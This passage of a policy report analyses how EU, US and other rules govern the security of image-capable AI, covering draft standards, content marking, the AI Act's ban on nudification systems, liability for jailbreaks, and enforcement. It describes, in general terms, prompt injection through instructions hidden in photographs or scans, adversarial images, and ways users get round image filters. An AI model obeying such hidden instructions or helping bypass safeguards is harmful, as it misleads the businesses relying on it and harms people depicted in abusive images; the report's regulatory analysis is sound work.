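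Two other European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards meant to support the AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. If the Commission approves a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers, unless shown otherwise (a "presumption of conformity").

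The work has run late. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that a dispute over whether to reuse 42001 delayed the work by more than a year. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and the way the standards fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed exceptional measures aimed at making the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

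In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. One reason the amending regulation gives is that the standards, which a private committee was writing, were late.

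CEN and CENELEC put prEN 18282, the draft closest to this report's subject, out for comment in May 2026 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The German comment period closed on 15 July. The committee must then address the comments, and national members must approve the draft, before the Commission can consider citing the standard. Until then the draft has no legal effect, and its cover page carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard.

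The draft deals with images more directly than EN 304 223 does. Its example of an adversarial input is an image with artificial noise that misleads a recognition system. It defines indirect prompt injection as placing instructions in data that an AI system later processes, which is broad enough to include instructions placed in a photograph. For most kinds of attack, it has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control, but it covers threats specific to generative AI in about one page.

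The draft is for high-risk systems, though companies can apply it to others. It concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how a system behaves, which describes a fraudster who hides an instruction in a photograph more clearly than an ordinary user who asks an image generator for an intimate fake. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, provided it justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is useful while defences are immature, but it makes compliance harder to compare.

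### Does any standard set a pass mark for image attacks?

Three American sources of guidance are also widely used. NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, in addition to its taxonomy of attacks. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, keeps a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods that attackers have used or could use against AI. ETSI cites all three, but a company can conform to EN 304 223 without consulting them.

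| Body | Main output | Legal force | Treatment of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | EN 304 223, security requirements | Voluntary | One example involving a multimodal model |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | prEN 18282, draft security standard | None unless finished and cited | Altered images, and a definition of injection that can include photographs |
| ISO/IEC | 42001, a management system | Voluntary, with certification available | Concerns the organisation, not particular inputs |
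| NIST | Risk framework and taxonomy of attacks | Voluntary | Taxonomy covers attacks on image classifiers and multimodal models |
| OWASP | List of ten main risks | None | Describes instructions hidden in images |
| MITRE | ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks | None | Includes attacks on face recognition |

OWASP's 2025 list ranks prompt injection first and describes an attack in which an image with hidden instructions accompanies harmless text. An engineer planning a test of the claims app would find this example more useful than anything about images in EN 304 223. OWASP and MITRE can also add new attacks without waiting for national bodies to vote. But their catalogues only list attacks to try and don't set an acceptable number of failures.

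None of the published documents in the table sets a pass mark for image attacks. The draft prEN 18282 has a clause headed "Acceptance criteria", but the free sample omits the clause's text, and the committee can still change it. The clause might set figures or require each provider to choose and justify its own.

Standards bodies have good reasons to hesitate to set one maximum failure rate for every use. Any published set of attacks soon becomes outdated, and a failure rate that is tolerable in an app for sorting holiday photographs would be unacceptable in cancer diagnosis. But a standard could still specify the test method and require companies to publish their results, or set different limits for different uses. If it does neither, an insurer cannot tell from a claim of conformity which of two models is harder to fool.

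### How an industry specification came close to law

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a consortium of technology and media companies, launched in 2021 and publishes a specification called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or image generator that uses it attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a picture came from and how it has changed. The signature lets a checking tool detect later tampering. C2PA (2025) notes that the specification defines how tools create and verify these records, but not how companies implement the specification.

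A valid signature on a Content Credentials record shows who signed it and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the scene was real. A screenshot usually loses the record. Adoption has still been wide, and C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have working applications of Content Credentials.

The consortium has also taken its specification to ISO, where it became a draft international standard, ISO/DIS 22144, in January 2025. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* reports that the information-science association, which was consulted in the ballot, voted "No" with comments. It thought the technical details were fine but wanted the drafters to check which versions of other standards the text cited. A "No" vote can thus be a request for corrections, and such requests are one reason standards take time.

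Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can detect it as artificial. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The Act does not name a technology. Independent experts wrote a more detailed voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, with help from AI companies, civil society groups and academics. Under the code, providers add signed metadata and an invisible watermark to their output, keep existing marks on uploaded pictures as far as technically feasible, and offer a free way to check whether their system made an image. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their detection tools work together so that fact-checkers do not have to try each one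 in turn.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA's technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code never names C2PA (IPTC, 2026). IPTC promotes C2PA among publishers, so it has an interest in that reading. It also says that no current technique has all four qualities the Act requires, which is why the code commits companies to further work.

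The code has practical force because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, although it does not give a presumption of conformity. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will assess those methods separately. For many companies, C2PA may now be the easiest way to comply with part of the law, though no legislature has required its use.

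The European Commission's list (2026) had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, 103 of whom had signed the part aimed at providers. Signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI, which developed Grok, was not on the list. It has the same legal duty as the others but must justify its methods itself.

Marking also solves only part of the problem. If someone fakes a photograph of a dent with a generator that follows the code, the insurer has a good chance of detecting the forgery. But the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a photograph is genuine, since a forger may have used an open-weight model that doesn't mark its images. And intimate fakes harm the people they depict even when they are labeled.

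### Who sits on the committees

Many of the companies that help write standards will later have to follow them. JTC 21 does not publish a list of participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

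The group acknowledges that its sample was incomplete. The Commission had told it that more than 200 experts took part. If the total was exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could range from 39 per cent, if none of the missing experts came from business, to 68 per cent, if all of them did. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who lists such work online, but consultants may well be more likely to list it because they need to attract clients.

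The European Commission later cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is also inconclusive, because some independents may be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted with business, and the Commission says it has no official statistics. The Commission had also acknowledged to the group that industry supplied most participants.

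Headcounts probably understate the advantage of large companies, because national delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on drafts, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar views and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, although a head of delegation must keep to the position agreed in their own country. On the British national committee, two of 89 members came from civil society.

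Four European organisations have a legal right to take part in writing standards on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They receive EU funding, and the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, but none of them has a vote. The four do not include an organisation specifically for people depicted in generated images.

The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had too much influence there. ETSI has nevertheless finished a general AI security standard, while JTC 21's is still a draft. ETSI had an easier task, though, because it started from a complete British text and did not have to satisfy the Commission's checklist.

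### Who should decide what is safe enough

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, raises a second objection, which would apply even to a perfectly balanced committee. The Act states its requirements in broad terms and leaves much of their meaning to standards. Companies have a strong incentive to follow those standards because doing so gives them legal protection. In practice, private bodies therefore do much of the rule-making, and they end up making value judgements about fundamental rights without the accountability of a legislature.

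Deciding how strict an image generator's filter should be requires such a judgement. A stricter filter blocks more abusive requests but also more lawful ones, such as those for medical illustrations and artistic nudes. Engineers can measure how many abusive requests get through and how many lawful ones are blocked, but they have no technical method for deciding how many artists it is acceptable to block to prevent one fake intimate image. The objection is therefore strongest against committees that set thresholds and much weaker against those that design test methods.

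Defenders of the system reply that legislators could not write such detail themselves. The European Commission argues that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that the companies that use the standards can reasonably take part in writing them. Some critics partly agree. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that laws would be even more complex if they had to set out every technical detail, but that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights.

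The Commission also stresses that it makes the final decision. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and a finished standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission has assessed and cited it. The European Parliament and member states can object even after that. The rejection of 42001 shows that the Commission is willing to refuse a standard that large companies had pushed for.

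But this is mainly a power to refuse drafts. The Commission says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Refusing a draft also causes delay, and the postponed deadlines show how disruptive that can be. The Act does allow the Commission to write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

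### Paying to read the rules

People who are not on a committee can comment on a draft during the public enquiry if they can get a copy. Some national bodies let people read drafts online for free while comments are open. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German catalogue entry for prEN 18282, lists the draft from 149.80 euros. DIN Media's *Authenticity of Information* (2025) lists the 165-page ISO draft on Content Credentials from 154.60 euros, and readers may also have to buy other ISO standards that the draft refers to. A volunteer group that helps victims of intimate fakes would find these prices harder to afford than an insurer would.

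In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which it had refused to give to two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing these four.

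The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential. The public would therefore gain a right to see a standard only after the committee has decided what it contains. When the Commission set out this position, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

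Standards bodies can operate without selling standards. ETSI, for example, lets anyone download EN 304 223 for free and relies heavily on contributions from its members, many of them companies. National bodies such as DIN earn part of their income from selling standards. If they offered free access, they would have to replace that income, perhaps with money from the same companies that critics already consider too influential.

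## How EU law turns security into a duty

A company can ignore a voluntary standard, but anyone who sells an image-capable system in the EU must follow the AI Act. The Act's security duties vary by system and use. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, requires tests of the most capable models, and bans systems that make certain sexual images.

| What the Act covers | Main security duty | Starting date | Highest fine for a large company |
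|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as face recognition | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 2 December 2027 | EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| The most capable general-purpose models | Adversarial testing and cybersecurity (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | The same |
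| Systems that make intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | No sale without reasonable and adequate safeguards, and no sale at all if this is their purpose (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover |

### High-risk systems

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected situations, while cybersecurity means withstanding attackers. The article covers inputs designed to make a model produce errors, which would include a doctored picture. It does not name prompt injection, but providers must also protect the system against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its output, including by hiding an instruction in a scan.

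The motor insurer's claims app is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not motor claims. Article 15 would therefore not require anyone to test the app with hidden instructions, although the EU's separate rules on digital resilience in finance still apply to the insurer. Software that detects tumours in CT scans will normally be high-risk, because medical-device law requires an outside body to assess most such software. In tests by Clusmann and colleagues, hidden text made models miss tumours, but the duty to guard against it does not begin until August 2028.

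Many products will escape the duty for longer. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only after a significant change to its design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to launch it before the rules take effect and change its design as little as possible afterwards.

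A provider can show compliance more easily once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, because following that standard creates a presumption of conformity. For face recognition and other biometric systems, a cited standard also lets the provider assess its own product. Without one, the provider needs an outside assessor. The delay in the standards therefore makes these systems harder to sell but more likely to be checked independently.

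According to recital 19 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the cybersecurity part, and it does not extend to accuracy or robustness. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, but their makers may get a different kind of relief. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product-safety laws already protect people equally well, and it can limit Article 15 and other duties in those cases.

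### The most capable general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and run inside many products. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a text-to-image model is likely to count as one if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. Specialised image generators usually need far less computing than the largest chatbots, so many probably fall below the higher threshold.

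Providers of models above this threshold must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. "Cybersecurity" here mainly means preventing theft of the model's parameters. These duties do little to protect a customer whose app obeys an attacker's instruction in a photograph, unless the provider treats such attacks as a systemic risk and tests for them.

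A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As with the marking code, signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to justify their own methods.

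The code names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Intimate images and child abuse material are not among them. In *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Seck and Maier (2026) of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, note that providers should consider these images as a possible risk but can decide for themselves whether to assess and reduce it. They call this discretion "far from desirable".

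The code is more specific about who in a company deals with a risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a signatory must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people assigned to them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This should make it easier to find out who failed to deal with a known risk. Assigning responsibilities does not help if the provider never listed intimate images as a risk.

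### Which pictures the ban covers

The ban that began on 2 December 2026 applies to models of any size. The amended Article 5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The article allows such material only if the person freely and explicitly agreed to that particular use of AI. A separate point bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

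Under Recital 12, intimate parts include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini falls outside the ban. Seck and Maier had pointed out this gap in the earlier proposals, because many of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal showed women in bikinis. The final text keeps the gap and also permits edits to an existing intimate picture, such as a new background, if they expose no more of the body and do not change the sexual activity shown.

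The ban on using such systems is even narrower. It applies to a deployer who sets out to make the forbidden material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately. A teenager who makes an intimate fake of a classmate therefore does not break the AI Act, but may well commit a crime under national law. An EU directive that member states must apply from 2027 will make it a crime in every member state to produce such images and then make them public. Someone who makes a fake and keeps it, or shows it to one friend, may still not be committing a crime in some countries.

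Most of the ban's effect will therefore have to come from its rules for providers.

### When weak safeguards make a system illegal

A provider breaks the ban by selling a system that is intended to make the forbidden material, or one that predictably makes it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. Labeling an app "for entertainment only" therefore does not help a developer who advertises that it can undress anyone in a photo.

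For every other system, an authority first has to show that the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features. After the Grok scandal, few providers of photo editors could claim they did not foresee such material. "Reproducible" is harder to apply because neither the article nor the recital defines it. It could mean that the same steps must produce the material nearly every time, or only that another tester can produce it again within a reasonable number of tries.

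The difference matters for image generators because they make a different picture each time. If a prompt succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, an inspector who repeats it 60 times has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden picture (1 − 0.95^60). The looser reading fits the law's purpose better, since abusers can try again as easily as inspectors. But under that reading, forbidden pictures would be a reproducible outcome of many capable image editors, whose legality would then depend almost entirely on their safeguards.

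The outcome must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". Typing a cleverly worded request involves no modification, and retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures is probably a significant one. It is less clear whether the term covers deleting a filter from a program, or downloading a small add-on file that someone else has trained and loading it into the model. Both take minutes, but the add-on can change what the model is able to draw. The text does not settle whether "significant" refers to the effort or the effect.

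Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. Under recital 12, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider that uses the industry's usual filters can therefore still fail if those filters do not work. Because the state of the art changes, safeguards that were adequate at launch may not be two years later. The recital's examples include removing material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, checking requests and finished pictures, and detecting abusive accounts. Providers do not have to use all of these, but they will need test records to show that the safeguards they choose work.

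Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, but under the recital, a sufficient reduction is enough. Read literally, the article could outlaw almost every capable editor, because no known safeguard stops every attack. The recital's reading is more workable, but it cannot override the article if a court finds that the two conflict.

Finally, the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The law sets no deadline. Recital 12 sets a higher standard for companies that keep control of their system, for instance by offering it through a website, because they can watch for misuse and give people a way to report it. Under the recital, providers of open-source systems need only make corrections that are reasonable given how they distributed the system. They still have a duty to correct misuse, and the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems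 does not extend to prohibited practices.

### The ban applied to three invented products

The products below are an app that undresses people in photographs, a general photo editor with filters, and an image model that anyone can download.

| | Undressing app | Photo editor | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for forbidden images? | Yes | No | No |
| Foreseeable and reproducible? | No need to ask | Foreseeable, and reproducible if tests succeed repeatedly | Depends largely on the training pictures |
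| Possible without significant modification? | No need to ask | Yes, if a prompt is enough | Disputed if users load add-on files |
| Safeguards that count | Reliable proof of consent | Filters, account checks, quick repairs | Mainly those inside the model |
| Likely result | Illegal | Legal while the safeguards work | Uncertain |

The undressing app is the easiest case because its purpose is to make the forbidden pictures. Filters against other kinds of abuse would not make it lawful. Under Recital 12, a version could be lawful if it reliably collects the consent of the person in the picture and can demonstrate that consent. The only safeguard Mantzarlis and Shultz found in their audit was a checkbox for the user, which does not prove that the person depicted consented. For a more serious check, the app might ask that person to confirm their identity and approve the picture. Seck and Maier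 warn that such checks create privacy risks, especially for sex workers.

One critic, Semenzin, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, wants the person who makes or shares a picture, not the victim, to have to prove consent. The recital partly addresses this by requiring providers of apps built to make intimate pictures to be able to demonstrate consent, but it does not create the same duty for individual users.

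The photo editor could be legal at launch and become illegal later. Suppose its provider tried 3,000 hostile requests before launch and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the failure rate for attacks of that kind is probably no more than about 0.1 per cent. In January a new wording spreads on a forum and works one time in five. Until then, the provider was probably within the law if it could not reasonably have foreseen the attack. It probably still is if it blocks the wording within two days of the first reports. If it leaves the wording working for two months, it has failed to correct reported misuse, however good its original tests were.

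The downloadable model is harder to judge. Its developer can put a filter in the accompanying software, but anyone who runs the software can remove it. Choices made during training last longer. The developer has a good argument if it left sexual pictures out of the training data and the model cannot draw intimate parts until someone retrains it, but a weak one if the model learned from explicit pictures and only the removable filter stops it from producing them. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, but it could publish a corrected version, withdraw the old one and ask other sites to do the same.

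The ban also may not apply to this product. Article 5 covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds parts such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only a file of parameters might therefore fall outside the ban, while whoever turns the file into a working app would be the app's provider. But recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so legislators clearly expected the ban to cover some of them. It is more likely to cover a download that includes the software to run the model than a bare file.

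### Should a provider answer for jailbreaks?

While legislators were still negotiating the ban, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch supported it but argued for limiting providers' liability. Its *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) argues that no one can guarantee that users will never get round a safeguard. It would hold providers liable only if they failed to install adequate safeguards, and would not ban systems whose safeguards can be bypassed only with considerable effort. If another developer removed a model's safeguards and built a new product, it would hold that developer responsible for the product. AlgorithmWatch feared that a stricter rule would discourage open-source development.

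Under Recital 12, a successful jailbreak does not by itself make a system illegal, but providers should take account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention". A provider therefore cannot rely on a simple word filter and then blame users who get past it by misspelling the forbidden words. Article 5 itself refers to foreseeable misuse and does not use the word "circumvention", but a well-known jailbreak would seem to be foreseeable misuse.

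Like the recital, AlgorithmWatch wants providers to test their safeguards continuously, strengthen them when necessary and let users report weaknesses. They differ mainly on jailbreaks of moderate difficulty, such as one that takes an afternoon to work out but that anyone can copy once it is online. AlgorithmWatch's "considerable effort" wording could excuse the provider because the first attacker worked hard. The recital gives more weight to whether the provider could have expected the attack and whether it acted once it knew. This rule is better for victims, because the provider can repair the system and they cannot. It is also more expensive for small developers, who have to keep track of new attacks long after a release.

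### A legal test without a pass mark

Seck and Maier raised a broader objection in March 2026, when only the proposals existed. They argued that the drafts did not explain which safeguards would be good enough, and that each provider might judge effectiveness differently. The final recital lists possible measures but still sets no maximum attack success rate.

Suppose the photo editor receives 50,000 hostile requests a month. Without filters, 80 per cent would succeed and produce 40,000 forbidden pictures. With filters, 2 per cent succeed and produce 1,000. It would be accurate for the provider to report that it has cut the likelihood of a hostile request succeeding by 97.5 per cent, and for a victims' group to report 1,000 new abusive pictures every month. The law requires a sufficient reduction but does not specify whether to judge it by the percentage or by the number of pictures that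 remain.

Stricter filters would stop more unlawful pictures but also block more lawful ones, and recital 12 expressly protects uses such as medical imaging and virtual clothes fitting. A fixed limit would also need a fixed test. EU law often uses open wording for such reasons. Data protection law, for example, requires "appropriate" security without defining a level. Still, combining such an uncertain threshold with the AI Act's heaviest fines is uncomfortable.

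Harmonised standards will not remove the uncertainty, because the presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties for general-purpose models, but not the prohibitions in Article 5. The maker of a photo-editing tool could follow every European AI standard and still have to argue that the tool's safeguards are adequate.

The European Commission may provide more detail. It published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December 2026 and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines will supplement its general guidelines on prohibited practices, which the Commission acknowledges are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Guidelines that described a test method would still help providers and inspectors measure the same thing.

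Seck and Maier wanted the law to make providers explain in detail how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, so that independent experts could check. Article 5 has no such requirement. The AI Office does have to publish its decisions on breaches, so the first public indication of which safeguards count as adequate may come from a penalty decision.

### Who enforces the Act

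The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has supervised general-purpose models from the start but could not impose penalties until August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or EUR 15 million.

The July 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor for many finished products. It supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model. This rule has exceptions, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems provided by financial institutions. The Office also supervises AI in the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under the Digital Services Act. National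 market surveillance authorities supervise the remaining systems, except those that EU institutions use.

The AI Office therefore supervises Grok on the platform X and any image generator that OpenAI builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority supervises the insurer's claims app because the insurer rents its model from another company. The same is true of an undressing app that a small firm has built on someone else's model.

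A victim usually cannot see this difference, because an app's name does not reveal who trained its model. AlgorithmWatch wanted apps to disclose this. The AI Office has an online complaint form. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the Office tells people when their complaint falls outside its remit and can pass it to a national authority if they agree. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that the form does not accept complaints about general-purpose models under Articles 53 to 55, so it would not accept a complaint that Article 55 testing ignored intimate images.

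If a national authority has good reason to suspect a company that the AI Office supervises, it can also ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and a fake picture of someone can keep circulating during that time.

The AI Office and national authorities both have considerable powers on paper. The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how it works and keep relevant data. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. National authorities can access providers' documents, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Act allows access to source code only for high-risk systems, and only when documents and tests are not enough.

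The EU's general law on market surveillance allows authorities to obtain product samples under a cover identity and use them as evidence. In a case about intimate images, an inspector could test an app much as Mantzarlis and Shultz did, and may not need the source code. The test would show what the system does, though the provider's own test records would still help to show whether the provider knew about it.

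Staffing is a more immediate problem than legal power. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Under the amended Act, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding depends on the EU's annual budget.

Member states are less prepared. They had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, but by spring 2026 the Commission's public list named a national contact point for only eight of the 27, and three of those appointments were not yet final. Some countries may have chosen an authority without appearing on the list, and others have probably appointed one since. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had still not appointed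 a national supervisor.

These delays matter especially for the ban, because the national authorities are responsible for most small undressing apps. The AI Board cannot order a slow authority to act, because its role is limited to advice and coordination (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for breaching the ban is EUR 35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

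A technology group with an annual turnover of EUR 20 billion can be fined up to EUR 1.4 billion, while a firm with 15 employees and a turnover of EUR 4 million can be fined up to EUR 280,000. Under the rule for large companies, the smaller firm could be fined up to nearly nine times its annual turnover.

The rule for small firms makes sense for a start-up that has made an honest mistake. It makes less sense for an undressing app, whose owners could lose at most about three and a half weeks' income. An order to withdraw the app would threaten them more, provided the authority can find them and enforce it.

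The maximum fine also jumps steeply between size classes. The 2026 amendments gave "small mid-cap" companies, those just above the limits for small and medium-sized enterprises, the gentler rule for most breaches but not for the ban. For breaching the ban, a company with 200 employees and a turnover of EUR 50 million faces a ceiling of EUR 3.5 million. If it grows to 300 employees and a turnover of EUR 60 million, the ceiling rises to EUR 35 million, more than half its annual turnover. Actual fines may be much lower, since the Act requires fines to be proportionate and member states to consider the economic viability of small and mid-cap companies.

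The AI Office can also impose daily payments on companies it supervises until they obey an order. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about EUR 2.7 million a day for the technology group. For a company that hopes to delay a repair for several months, these payments could be a stronger incentive than a single fine.

### No known case yet on an image model

In its first days, the ban has not led to any publicly known AI Act case against an image-model provider. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, published on 2 December 2026, does not mention one. A national authority could have begun an investigation without announcing it.

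The Commission has started to use the AI Act on other matters. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Such requests come well before any finding that a company broke the law.

On the day the ban began, the Commission also sent questions about nudification apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which it is also using to investigate Grok on X. The Act lets the Commission question the few large companies through which many people find such apps, without first tracing each app's developer.

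## How the United States, the United Kingdom and China set their rules

The EU requires providers of image generators to have adequate safeguards but does not say how effective these must be. US federal law imposes no such general duty, and some states have written their own rules. The UK relies on criminal offences and on duties for online platforms. China's authorities set numeric tests and review many services before the public can use them.

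### The US duty to remove images

Congress has set no security standard for image-capable models. A software company would break no federal AI law by selling the insurer's claims app in the United States without testing whether it follows instructions hidden in photographs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could still act if the company made false claims about the app's security.

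The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the main U.S. federal law on intimate images made with AI. The Act criminalizes knowingly publishing a realistic intimate fake of an identifiable adult without consent, if publication causes harm or the publisher intends it to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the fake shows a minor. Someone who makes a fake of an adult and shows it to nobody does not commit this offence.

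The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate picture, real or fake, within 48 hours of receiving a signed request from the person it shows. The request must identify the picture, state in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication, and give their contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A cropped or slightly altered copy is not identical, so the person may have to send another request for each version.

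According to the FTC (2026), enforcement of this duty began on 19 May 2026, a year after President Trump signed the Act. Victims can report platforms on a dedicated website, and each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Platforms therefore have a financial reason to remove a picture even when they doubt the request, and the Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting.

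Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to large companies including Alphabet, Apple, Meta and X to remind them of the removal duty, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. After enforcement began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It wrote that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, but that this was not a formal finding. The FTC is not publicly known to have sued anyone under the removal duty.

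The complaint in these letters is narrow. A nudification company could address it by adding a request form and still undress people in photographs. It is also unclear how many image generators the duty covers. The duty applies to public services that mainly host user material, or that regularly publish or make available intimate images without consent. The second description fits a nudification site better than a general photo editor that returns each picture only to the user who requested it.

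### Voluntary federal testing and binding state laws

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order encourages developers to share certain new models with the government for security assessment up to 30 days before wider release. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Sharing a model is voluntary, and the order sets no standard that a shared model must meet.

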